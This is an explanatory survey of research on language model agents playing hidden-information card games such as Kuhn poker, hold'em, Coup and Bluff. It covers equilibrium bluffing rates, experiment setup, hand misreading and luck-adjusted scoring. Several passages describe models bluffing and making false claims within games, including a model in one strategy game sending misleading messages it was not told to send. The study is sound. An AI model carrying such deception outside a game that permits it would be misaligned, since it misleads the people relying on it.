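# Bluffing, Deception and Strategy in Language Model Agents Playing Hidden-Information Card Games

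## Hidden information, bluffing and equilibrium in card games

A card game has imperfect information when each player sees only some of the cards. Poker is the best-known example. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board. Private information is what one player knows and the others do not, mainly the cards in that player's hand. Players must infer what the others hold from how they act, and because everyone does this, everyone has a reason to mislead.

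Since at least 2023, researchers have had language model agents play such games. Each agent is a large language model, the sort of system behind ChatGPT, that receives the state of the game as text and replies with a move, often after writing out its reasoning. Researchers want to learn how these models reason about cards they cannot see, when they mislead an opponent, and whether they do it well. In the smaller games, bluffing well can be defined exactly, because mathematicians have worked out how often a good player bluffs.

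### The games

The smallest of these games is Kuhn poker. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn cut poker down to two players and three cards so that he could compute every optimal strategy. The cards are a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in an ante of one chip and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks (declines to bet) or bets one chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. With six possible deals and five possible courses of betting, a hand can go only thirty ways. A player holding the queen knows only that the opponent has the jack or the king. Players can mislead each other only through their choices in the betting, by betting the jack as if it were the king or checking the king as if it were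 a lower card.

Leduc hold'em adds a second round of betting and a shared card. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) introduced it as a version of Texas hold'em that keeps the strategic elements of the full game but is small enough to analyse. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the usual rules. The deck has six cards: a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Both players ante one chip and get one private card. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with a limit of two raises. Between the rounds the dealer turns up one public card. A player whose private card matches it wins; otherwise the higher card wins. A jack is therefore a weak hand that becomes the best one if the public card is the other jack, which is among the five cards its holder cannot see. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025)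 kept the name but used a full deck of 52 cards, so its bluffing rates do not carry over to the six-card version.

Texas hold'em is the form of poker that professionals play. Each player gets two private cards, and five community cards appear in stages: three (the flop), one (the turn) and one more (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each stage. Two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot. "Heads-up" means two players, and "no-limit" means that a player may bet any amount up to everything they have. Some experiments, such as those in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), use the limit version, which has fixed bet sizes. Before any community card appears, a player looking at two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. Good players therefore think about the opponent's range, meaning all the hands the opponent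 could hold given how they have played, each with its probability. Bet size can also influence whether an opponent folds. A player with a worthless hand can bet a very large amount to make an opponent fold a better one, and a player with a very good hand can bet a small amount to keep an opponent with a worse one in the game.

Coup works differently, because in Coup players make claims. Huynh (2026), in *CoupVisor*, sets out the full rules. The deck holds fifteen cards, three copies each of five characters, and every player starts with two face-down cards and two coins. Each character has a power:

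- the Duke takes three coins, and blocks foreign aid;
- the Assassin pays three coins to make another player lose a card;
- the Captain steals two coins, and blocks stealing;
- the Ambassador swaps cards with the deck, and also blocks stealing;
- the Contessa blocks an assassination.

To use a character's power in Coup, a player claims to hold that character, truthfully or not. Any opponent may challenge the claim by demanding proof. If the player cannot show the card, they lose one of their cards. If they can, the challenger loses a card, and the player swaps the proven card for a new one from the deck. Without claiming a character, a player can take one coin, take two as foreign aid, or pay seven for a coup, which makes the target lose a card and which nobody can stop. A player who begins a turn with ten or more coins must launch a coup. A player who has lost both cards is eliminated, and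 the last player left wins.

In Bluff, called Cheat in Britain, the players share out a whole deck. On each turn, a player lays one or more cards face down and announces their number and rank. The first player must announce aces, the next twos, and so on up to kings, then back to aces. Anyone may challenge the claim, in which case the cards just played are turned face up and whoever was wrong picks up the entire pile. The first player to run out of cards wins, though in some variants the others play on until one loser remains. Players cannot see each other's hands or the cards in the pile. The common rules do not allow passing, so a player with no card of the required rank has to lie. Some versions do allow it, so lie counts from the two versions are barely comparable.

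### Kuhn poker worked through

Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent has bet. The opponent has either the jack or the king, and the player cannot tell which. These two situations form an information set, which consists of all the game situations that look the same to the player who must act. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) points out that a player has to choose by the same rule in every situation inside an information set. The player with the queen therefore cannot call only when the opponent has the jack.

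The player can form a belief, which assigns a probability to each hand the opponent might hold. Before any betting, a player holding the queen should assign a probability of one half each to the jack and the king. A bet changes these probabilities by an amount that depends on how often the opponent bets with each card. If the opponent bets with every king and one jack in three, the chance that a bet comes from a jack is (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or one quarter.

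When a player holding the queen faces a bet, the pot holds three chips (two antes and the bet), and calling costs one. If p is the probability that the bettor has the jack, calling gains 3p and loses 1 − p on average compared with folding. These are equal when p = 1/4, so the player is indifferent if bluffs make up exactly a quarter of the bets. The player should always call if they make up more and always fold if they make up less. Since the opponent is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king, bluffs make up a quarter of the bets when the opponent bets the jack one third as often as the king.

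A first player who checks a jack and folds to any bet loses the ante every time. Betting the jack risks one more chip to win the two in the pot, so the bet breaks even if the opponent folds one time in three. The opponent never folds a king and holds a queen half the time, so to make the bet break even they must fold the queen two thirds of the time and call with it one third. If they call less often than that, the first player should bet every jack, and if they call more often, the first player should never bluff.

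A best response is the move or strategy that earns most against a given opponent or belief, and the last two paragraphs are full of them: always call, always fold, always bluff, never bluff. None of these is stable, because each one gives the other player a reason to change. What is stable is a pair of mixed strategies, rules that choose between moves at random with fixed probabilities. When no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, list the equilibria of Kuhn poker in terms of one number, α, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/3:

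| Situation | With the jack | With the queen | With the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens: how often to bet | α | never | 3α |
| First player has checked and faces a bet: how often to call | never | 1/3 + α | always |
| Second player, after a check: how often to bet | 1/3 | never | always |
| Second player faces a bet: how often to call | never | 1/3 | always |

The first player does not open with a bet when holding the queen, because only a second player with the king would call. α cannot exceed 1/3 because 3α is a probability. Against a second player at equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1 chip with the jack and 1/3 of a chip with the queen, and gains an average of 7/6 chips with the king, whether betting or checking it. The three cards are equally likely, so the first player's average is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) ÷ 3, or −1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought this disadvantage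 plausibly came from having to take the initiative.

At α = 0 in the table, the first player never bluffs, and this is still perfect play provided they also never open by betting with the king. Anyone grading the first player therefore can't treat a missing bluff as a mistake in itself, though the ratio of jack bets to king bets can be wrong. The second player has no such freedom and must bluff with the jack one time in three after a check.

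Exploitability measures the harm of bluffing at the wrong ratio, as the amount an opponent could win from a strategy if they knew it perfectly but couldn't see the player's card. At the equilibrium with α = 1/3, the first player bets every king and one jack in three, and loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the first player never bluffs, every bet is a king, so the opponent's best response is to fold every queen to a bet, and the loss doubles to 1/9. If the first player bets every jack, half of the bets that a queen faces are bluffs, so the best response is to call with every queen, and the loss rises to 5/18. Always bluffing therefore adds four times as much to the equilibrium loss as never bluffing. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) uses a related score for a pair of strategies, which is the sum of what each player could earn with a best response to the other. At equilibrium the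 two values are −1/18 and +1/18, so the score is zero.

Neither of those mistakes loses chips on average against an opponent who stays at equilibrium. When an opponent holding the queen calls exactly a third of the time, betting the jack and checking it have the same expected value, so it doesn't matter how often the first player does either. For example, Murgoci and colleagues wrote a set of deliberately flawed Kuhn players and had an equilibrium strategy play against them. Averaged over both seats, the equilibrium strategy broke exactly even against two of these players, although a best response would have won a quarter of a chip per hand from each. Equilibrium play is safe, but in this game it can fail to punish a badly wrong bluffing rate, and then the fault will not show in the chip count.

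The right bluffing rate also depends on the ratio of bet to ante, and Kuhn solved the game for other ratios. When the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player has a single best strategy, which is to bet every king and bluff at a fixed rate. When the bet is larger than the ante but less than double, the first player always checks the king and never bluffs, and only the second player bluffs. When the bet is double the ante, the game is even and has an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs. A model that has picked up "bluff about a third of the time" from a text on Kuhn poker has therefore learned a rate for one-chip bets and one-chip antes, which may not suit other stakes.

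The equilibrium in Leduc hold'em has no neat formula, but a computer can find an equilibrium strategy. In the equilibrium that Murgoci and colleagues computed, the first player opens by betting about 7 per cent of jacks and about three quarters of queens and kings. After a check, the second player bets 30 per cent of jacks. The pattern resembles Kuhn poker, with more bluffing from the player who has seen the other check.

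In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average over both seats, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee fails with three or more players. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes three-player Kuhn poker, with an ace added to the deck, and even there an equilibrium is hard to find by hand. In the known equilibria, the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without leaving equilibrium or reducing their own winnings. An opponent can therefore play an equilibrium strategy and still do worse because of the second player's choice. Coup, with up to six players, has the same problem, so the word "optimal" needs care there.

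### Bluffs, false claims and deception

A bluff is a move that represents a stronger hand than the player holds. The simplest example is betting with a jack in Kuhn poker, which is how Kuhn defined bluffing in that game. Under the rules, a bet only means putting a chip in the pot, whichever card the player holds. The opponent may infer a strong hand from the bet, but the bettor has made no statement that could be true or false.

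A false claim is an explicit untrue statement about one's own cards. A Coup player makes one by taking three coins as the Duke without holding a Duke. The statement "I have the Duke" is either true or false, and the rules include a way to check it. Coup players often call this bluffing too, and in a loose sense it is, but the distinction is useful because a model might be willing to do one and reluctant to do the other. Poker can also contain false claims if the experimenter lets the players talk. For example, a player who bets with a jack is bluffing, and if the player also sends the message "I have the king", the bluff is accompanied by a false claim.

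Deception is broader than bluffing and covers any move or statement that a player chooses because it will leave someone else with a false belief. Checking a king in the hope that a weaker hand will bet, which poker players call slow-playing, can be deceptive without being a bluff. A model that claims a Duke because it misread its hand has made a false claim without deceiving in this sense. The same is arguably true of a player of Cheat who has no honest move under the rules. Researchers with the full record of the cards can count bluffs and false claims directly, but to identify deception they need evidence about why the player made the move, which is much harder to get.

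A bluff may work against a weak opponent by fooling them, but at equilibrium the opponent knows how often the bettor bluffs and still cannot do better. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet believes there is a one-in-four chance that the bettor has the jack, and over many hands this belief is exactly right. In any single hand, the bet lowers the believed chance of a jack from a half to a quarter, which moves the belief away from the truth if the bettor has the jack and towards it by the same amount if the bettor has the king.

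Similar arithmetic applies to claims in Coup. Suppose an opponent opens by claiming the Duke, and the player deciding whether to challenge has no Duke. Three of the thirteen cards that player cannot see are Dukes, so the chance that the opponent's two cards include at least one is 1 − 45/78, about 42 per cent. The claim itself is also evidence. Huynh's advice program assumes that players make a given claim about 85 per cent of the time when they hold the character and about 15 per cent of the time when they do not. With those rates, the chance that the claim is true rises to about 81 per cent. Against a habitual liar, it would stay near 42 per cent.

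In Huynh's formulation, a challenge is worthwhile when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, where q is the probability that the claim is true, G is the gain from catching a false claim and L is the loss from challenging a true one. If G and L are equal, the player should challenge only when the claim is more likely false than true, and so should not challenge this one. With more players, a challenger should be even more confident that the claim is false, because everybody else benefits when a liar loses a card, but only the challenger bears the loss from a mistaken challenge. Huynh's program does challenge more readily as the number of players falls to three and then two. A player who has one card left, faces a real Assassin and holds no Contessa loses nothing by claiming to have one, since the alternative is elimination.

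Many successful deceptions never come to light during play. Ganzfried notes that when one poker player bets and the other folds, the folding player's card stays hidden. Under the usual rules, the bettor doesn't have to show anything either. In Coup, a claim that nobody challenges also goes unchecked. Opponents therefore learn mostly from failed bluffs, which are a poor sample for estimating how often a player bluffs.

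### Solvers and the earlier poker programs

A solver is a program that computes near-equilibrium play, and most poker solvers use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) or a descendant of it. The program plays against itself repeatedly. At each information set, it calculates how much better each available move would have done than its current mixture of moves, and weights the difference by how likely the cards and the opponent's play were to lead there. This weighted difference is the move's regret. The program keeps a running total of each move's regret and, on the next pass, plays moves in proportion to their positive totals. In Kuhn poker, if a player holding the queen folds too often, regret builds up for not having bet the jack, so the program bluffs more. Regret then builds up for not having called with the queen. The strategies keep shifting in response to each other, but in a two-player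 game with opposed interests, their average over all the passes approaches an equilibrium. Dai and colleagues describe a faster variant, CFR+, as the standard solver for large poker games.

Programs of this kind showed long ago that a machine can bluff. In 2015, the University of Alberta group published Cepheus, which plays heads-up limit hold'em so close to equilibrium that a perfect counter-strategy would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em in 2017, and its successor Pluribus reached superhuman strength in the six-player game in 2019. Both built their strategies on forms of CFR, and their bluffs came from that calculation. This work was done years before anyone had a language model play cards. A language model has usually had no such training and relies on what it learned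 from text, including a great deal of writing about poker. Open questions remain about how such a general system plays, and why.

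## Choosing the game and setting up the agent

An experiment can only measure what its game records. A poker engine logs cards and bets but no statements, so poker without a chat channel cannot show whether a model will lie outright. Players lie often in Coup, but there is no exact figure for how often a good player would lie. It makes sense to choose the research question first, then the game, then the agent.

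### Which game

A small solvable game is the natural choice for testing whether a model bluffs at the right rate. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) presents a library of ten games and scores Kuhn and Leduc poker by exploitability, hold'em by chips won per hand and Bluff by win rate. Of these measures, only exploitability does not depend on which opponent the model happened to play. It takes some work to compute for a language model, which does not come with a table of probabilities. The experimenter has to put the model in each information set many times and count its moves. This is easy in Kuhn poker, which has twelve information sets, but infeasible in no-limit hold'em.

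One drawback of small games is that the best models now play them well. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had models play 50 two-player betting games and solved 27 of them exactly. Against equilibrium play in those 27, five leading models broke even, and 99.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's scored decisions were as good as the best available move. The games that separated the models most were too large to solve. Small games are still useful for studying bluffs, because a model can break even against an equilibrium opponent while bluffing far too often or too rarely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) takes a middle course by using an enlarged version of Kuhn poker.

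A game with spoken claims is better for studying lying because a program can count the lies. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a two-player version of Bluff and labels a play deceptive if at least one face-down card does not match the announced rank. Players can choose to lay down no cards, so they never have to lie. Bluffs in poker are harder to label. A jack in Kuhn poker is plainly weak, but in hold'em the experimenter has to decide which hands count as weak, and that depends on the opponent's range.

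The number of players also matters, because equilibrium is a reliable benchmark for two players with opposed interests but not for larger groups. Motives are also harder to infer with more players. Saba Imran had six language models play 53 games of Coup, and in one game Gemini 2.5 Pro let an assassination go unchallenged partly because the target was the player it considered the biggest threat. Its decision not to challenge is therefore not evidence that it believed the claim. In elimination games, players who survive longer make more decisions and so tend to tell more lies per game, which makes lies per opportunity a fairer measure.

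The last choice about the game is whether anything carries over between hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gave both players 200 big blinds at the start of every hand, so each hand was a separate event and the results of 5,000 hands were easy to average. GameLab's *Can frontier AI models actually play Gin Rummy?* instead carried scores forward until one player reached 100 points. This is closer to how people play, but the right amount of risk then depends on the score, so nobody can judge a hand on its own.

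### Games the model already knows

Kuhn poker, hold'em and Coup all appear in models' training text. Imran concedes that the models already knew Coup, so their play may come more from strategy articles than from reasoning during the game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes this in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a model recognises the game's name and recalls the memorised move.

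One response is to disguise the game. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, turned tic-tac-toe into a contest in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a magic square, so the game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe. A harder version added 5 to every number. Two of the six models did clearly worse on this version (GPT-5 nano fell from 88 to 79 per cent optimal moves), while the other four did not. About a quarter of the summaries of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's reasoning on the harder version mentioned tic-tac-toe, and the model chose an optimal move 99 per cent of the time. Recognition can't explain all of that success, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Tic-tac-toe also has no hidden information, so the findings apply only loosely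 to the card games considered here.

Shadarevian and colleagues went further and generated new games. Their program draws a deck, hand sizes, a betting order and extras such as peeking at an opponent's card, then discards games that random play shows to be lopsided or broken. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates. No model can have memorised the solution to such a game, though general knowledge of betting still helps, and the researchers wanted to measure that. However, the rulebooks are long, at between 8,600 and 39,000 characters. For Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, more than half of its extra losses in larger games disappeared once the researchers allowed for the length of the rules, so some of its apparent weakness in strategy may have been difficulty reading the rules.

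An easier check is to keep Kuhn poker but change the bet size. If the bet is one and a half times the ante, the first player should never bluff. A model that still bets a third of the time when it holds a jack has probably memorized the solution to the standard game.

### The Coup prompt

Imran's write-up of the experiment shows what an agent sees, because it includes both the prompt template and a filled-in copy. The prompt first describes Coup as a bluffing card game. It then lists every player's coins and number of cards, a public log of past moves, the model's own cards and coins, and the players the model can target. A short reminder of the rules follows, then an instruction to choose wisely.

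In the filled-in copy, the model is player 2 in the second round, with a Contessa, a Captain and two coins. According to the log, player 1 took three coins as the Duke, and player 4 challenged and lost a Captain. Player 1 then shuffled the Duke back and drew a new card. A careful player can infer that only one Captain is still unaccounted for and that player 1 may no longer have a Duke. Player 2 can truthfully claim the Captain to steal, but would have to falsely claim the Duke to take three coins.

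The heading above the list of character powers includes the words "you can bluff having these". Because the prompt permits lying, the model's false claims show how it lies when allowed to, but not whether it would have thought of lying by itself. Some models do mislead opponents without being told they can. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game with a hidden map and free messages, the prompt only described the rules, but losing models still sent messages that made them seem stronger than they were.

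A model's bluffing rate can depend on how the prompt is worded, and the size of the effect varies from model to model. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) used a game in which each player gets a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and sets a threshold above which to challenge the other's claim. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 per cent to between 65 and 67 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 per cent. The increase for GPT-4o-mini was almost as large as the spread across the models in the study, whose bluffing rates ran from 11 to 73 per cent.

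Imran's reminder also omits the penalty for a caught bluff and the power of the Captain and the Ambassador to block stealing. A longer set of rules in the appendix includes both, along with a remark that players who avoid bluffing may fall behind. Imran describes each text as the rules given to the models, so it is unclear whether a model was given the longer one when choosing an action. A reckless bluff could therefore reflect a misjudgment of the risk or a prompt that left out the penalty.

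The goal stated in the prompt also varies. Imran's action prompt defines the goal only through the rule that a player with no cards left loses. Provost and colleagues instead tell the model that it is an expert whose sole aim is to maximise expected value, and that its opponent is a solver that approximates a Nash equilibrium. A model told this about its opponent has little reason to look for weaknesses to exploit.

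### Reasoning, memory, temperature and illegal moves

Most experimenters ask the model to write a reasoning trace before its move. In Imran's setup, the trace goes into a private field that the program stores and never shows again, even to the model that wrote it. A player who claimed the Duke last turn can therefore find the claim in the log but not the plan behind it. A second, optional field lets players talk to the table. The only false statements players can otherwise make in Coup are claims to hold a character. Table talk also lets a model reinforce a bluff, taunt opponents or give its plans away, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did.

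The order of the fields is worth checking because an explanation written after the action could not have influenced it. Provost and colleagues ask for one or two sentences of reasoning and then the action.

An agent's memory can cover the current hand, the current game or a whole series. GameLab showed each model the last three discards, as a stand-in for what a person would remember. Shadarevian and colleagues gave their agents no memory of earlier deals and did not tell them who the opponent was. This keeps the deals comparable but leaves an agent little chance to adapt.

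Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so it can hardly play a mixed strategy. GameLab used 1.0 because that was its default. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), a system that adds expert advice to a hold'em prompt, also used 1.0, because the models' extended-thinking modes required it. However, a model can vary its wording and still choose the same move. Shadarevian and colleagues found that models typically do not randomise as equilibrium play does, and that the strongest one almost always gave the same answer.

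A model will eventually reply with something the game engine cannot accept, and one policy is to count this as a loss. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test on Chinese chess, Qwen 3.7 Max won more often than most models when it could see the board, yet lost a quarter of its games through invalid or missing moves. A win rate alone would mix the ability to choose good moves with the ability to submit valid ones.

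Another policy is to substitute a legal move. Shadarevian and colleagues picked one at random, which affected at most 0.33 per cent of any model's moves. Li and colleagues picked the most conservative option, which affected fewer than 0.1 per cent of hands. The choice of substitute hardly matters at those rates, but at higher rates conservative moves would make a model look timid, and random moves would add bluffs it never chose.

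The third policy is to let the model try again. GameLab allowed up to three tries, and each retry prompt included an error message, the rejected reply and a list of available actions. Each of its five models tried at least once to discard a card it had just picked up, which the rules in the prompt forbid. Quoting the rejected move may be unwise with small models. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on two board games and a puzzle. On average, including the failed move and the error message in the transcript made that move about four times more likely per token (a word or piece of a word), though the effect was clear in only half of the models. Telling the models not to repeat the move made no difference. Describing the error without writing out the move removed most of the increase on average. This may not hold for much larger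 models, but describing the error instead takes no extra work.

### Setup faults that look like bad strategy

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the clearest case in their own work. They had capped replies at 1,024 tokens, and some models returned empty answers, which the program reading the replies silently replaced with fixed actions. This invalidated Kimi K2's published strategic profile. In a word-matching game in the same study, 36 per cent of the recorded moves came from cut-off replies. Their theoretical bluffing target was also wrong, because they had derived it from payoffs that differed from those in the code. They found these errors by going back to the raw transcripts, and they published a correction.

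Misread cards are harder to spot, because the resulting move is legal and the explanation sounds sensible. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, their best performer, misdescribed about 2 per cent of its hands in its reasoning. Usually it mistook offsuit cards (two different suits) for suited ones (the same suit), which are worth more because they can more easily make a flush. The mistake mostly occurred before the flop and persisted through the hand. Every model in the study made such errors, and the researchers think they explain some, but not all, of the gap between the models and the solver.

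In all five suit errors that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade. They write the king of hearts and nine of spades as Kh9s, and poker players write a suited king-nine as K9s, so the models may have read the final "s" as "suited". Five examples are too few to show this, but it would be easy to test by writing the suits out as words. If the errors go away, the benchmark was partly measuring how models read its notation.

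Other errors cannot be excused this way. Li and colleagues quote Claude Opus 4.6 describing its hand as an offsuit king-queen, "complete air with no pair", when it held a seven and a four. The board as the model described it included two more fours, which gave the model three of a kind. The full board also had a second three, which made the hand a full house.

Errors like these can make a count of bluffs too high or too low. If a model bets because it wrongly thinks it has a flush, the bet looks like a bluff from the cards, although the model was not trying to mislead anyone. If Claude Opus 4.6 had bet its imaginary king-queen, the log would have shown a value bet with a strong hand, although the model meant to bluff. The label in *The Point of No Return* has the same weakness, since it would count a player who mistakes a six for a nine as a liar.

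The experimenter can detect misreadings by asking the model about its cards before it moves and having a program check the answers against the log. It is better to ask whether the cards are suited, what the best five-card hand is, or which claims in Coup would be true than to ask the model only to restate its cards, because a model can copy Kh9s correctly and call it suited in the next sentence. Such questions may improve play, so some of the games should run without them.

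Decisions that fail the check belong in a separate column and should count neither as bluffs nor as chances to bluff. If a model bluffs with only one hand in fifty, a 2 per cent rate of misreading hands could in principle produce as many apparent bluffs as there are deliberate ones. Suit errors alone would rarely do that, since a weak hand usually stays weak whether or not its cards are of the same suit.

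### What a report must state

Readers can interpret a bluffing rate only if the report gives them:

- the rules and payoffs as the program implements them, the number of players, and anything that carries over between hands;
- every prompt in full, with a filled-in example, including any mention of bluffing, the goal or the opponent;
- the model versions, temperature, reasoning setting and limit on reply length;
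- what the agent can see of past moves, earlier hands and its own earlier reasoning, and whether it can talk to the table;
- the treatment of illegal, empty and late replies, with a count for each model;
- the definition of a bluff or false claim, including the cut-off for a weak hand;
- the rate of misread hands, and what became of those decisions in the count;
- any evidence that the models already knew the game, and any test with altered rules or stakes;
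- the number of games, the opponents, and the raw logs with cards, replies and reasoning traces, so that someone else can do the count again.

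## Measuring playing strength when luck decides most hands

Poker players measure their results as a win rate in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who is 250 big blinds ahead after 5,000 hands has a win rate of 5 bb/100. Some researchers instead use thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), and 10 mbb/hand equals 1 bb/100.

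The share of hands won is a poor measure of playing strength, as Ohanian found in *LLM Poker Arena* (2026), where six models played each other at heads-up hold'em. DeepSeek's model won 64 per cent of its hands, more than any other, but finished last, losing 318 big blinds per 100 hands, because it won many small pots and lost the large ones.

### How far luck can move a win rate

In any one hand, the cards usually matter more than skill. Most hands move a few big blinds from one player to the other, but occasionally a player loses a whole stack, which can be 200 big blinds. For heads-up no-limit hold'em with stacks that deep, a reasonable rough estimate for the standard deviation of the results is 15 big blinds per hand.

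The standard error of a win rate is the standard deviation per hand divided by the square root of the number of hands. With a standard deviation of 15 big blinds, the standard error after 300 hands is 15 ÷ √300, or 0.87 big blinds per hand, which is 87 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way. A model that is 50 bb/100 ahead after 300 hands could therefore have a true win rate anywhere from −120 to +220 bb/100, a range that includes both very weak and implausibly strong play.

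| Hands played | Standard error (bb/100) | 95 per cent margin (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 87 | ±170 |
| 1,000 | 47 | ±93 |
| 5,000 | 21 | ±42 |
| 80,000 | 5.3 | ±10 |
| 350,000 | 2.5 | ±5 |

Provost and colleagues estimate that strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), so distinguishing one from a break-even player would take about 350,000 hands. Ohanian writes that professionals need 50,000 to 100,000 hands for a reliable figure, but with results this variable, even 100,000 hands would leave a margin of error of ±9 bb/100.

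A 2015 match shows how many hands it can take to separate skill from luck. Four leading professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and finished a combined 7,327 big blinds ahead, according to The Robot Report. That is 9 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), a huge margin by professional standards. Yet Tuomas Sandholm, who directed Claudico's development, called the match a statistical tie, and Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, placed the result on the edge of statistical significance. The professionals' individual results, over 20,000 hands each, ranged from a loss of 4 bb/100 to a win of 26 bb/100.

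### Removing the luck

Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", which adjusts the result of each hand for luck. Whenever the dealer turns a card, or a player whose strategy the experimenter knows makes a random choice, AIVAT compares the estimated value of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened. It then subtracts the difference from the player's result, which lowers the result after good luck and raises it after bad luck.

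Kuhn poker is small enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose a model plays first against a solver at equilibrium. The first player can expect −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and 7/6 with the king, which averages −1/18 before the deal. A model dealt the king has therefore gained 7/6 + 1/18, or 11/9 chips, by luck, which AIVAT subtracts from its result. AIVAT adds 17/18 for a jack and 5/18 for a queen. The three adjustments sum to zero, so they don't change the model's average over many deals.

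The solver's card and its choices also involve luck. Suppose the model bets with the jack. The solver calls with every king and a third of its queens, so two times in three it calls and the model loses two chips. Otherwise the solver folds and the model wins one. The model's average result is −1, and AIVAT records −1 whichever card the solver held and whether or not it called. Adding the 17/18 for the jack gives −1/18. Every hand in which the model makes no losing mistake scores exactly −1/18.

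If the model instead opens by betting the queen, a solver calls with the king and folds with the jack. The bet is worth −1/2 on average, and adding 5/18 gives −2/9. This is a sixth of a chip lower than −1/18. That difference is the average loss from the mistake, and the calculation reveals it the first time the model makes the bet. An experimenter using only the raw chip results, a win of one or a loss of two each time, would need hundreds of such hands to be confident that the bet was wrong.

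Nobody has exact values for no-limit hold'em, so AIVAT uses estimates and some luck remains in the score. Poor estimates leave more noise but do not bias the score, because AIVAT uses the same estimates for the value it subtracts and the average it adds. Burch and colleagues proved that the score is unbiased for any fixed set of estimates, so a player cannot get a better score by adapting to the scoring method.

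Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed in no-limit hold'em by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68 per cent in a test on a million hands that a small poker program played against itself. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a 68 per cent cut means about a tenth as many hands are needed. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the evaluations of Pluribus and another poker program, DeepStack, among AIVAT's main uses.

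AIVAT achieves its full variance reduction only when at least one player's strategy is known, and that strategy is normally available for a solver but not for a language model. In a match between two language models, AIVAT can correct only for the luck of the cards.

Duplicate deals are the usual alternative. The players play the same shuffled deck twice and swap seats in between, so if one gets aces against kings in the first hand, the other gets the aces in the second. Softmax pairs hands this way in its OS Poker contest, and GameLab did the same for whole games of gin rummy. The method requires no knowledge of anyone's strategy, but it does not remove the luck in the players' choices. A bluff may be called in the first hand and get a fold in the second. The experimenter must also count each pair as one result when calculating the standard error, and keep the models from remembering the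 first hand while they play the second.

### Scores against a near-equilibrium program

The most informative scores for language models come from the GTO Wizard Benchmark, which Provost and colleagues published in March 2026. Each model received a plain prompt and no outside tools, and played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program from a company that teaches poker theory. The program computes near-equilibrium play during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands.

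| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error | Raw result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
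| Folds every hand | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |
| Moves at random | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 | 2.2 | −332.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead of a superhuman poker program in actual chips, but after the luck adjustment, both had lost by about four standard errors or more. Without the adjustment, Provost and colleagues could have reported that both models beat the program. Playing ten times as many hands instead would have been slow and expensive, since GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands already took 636 hours and cost $1,915.

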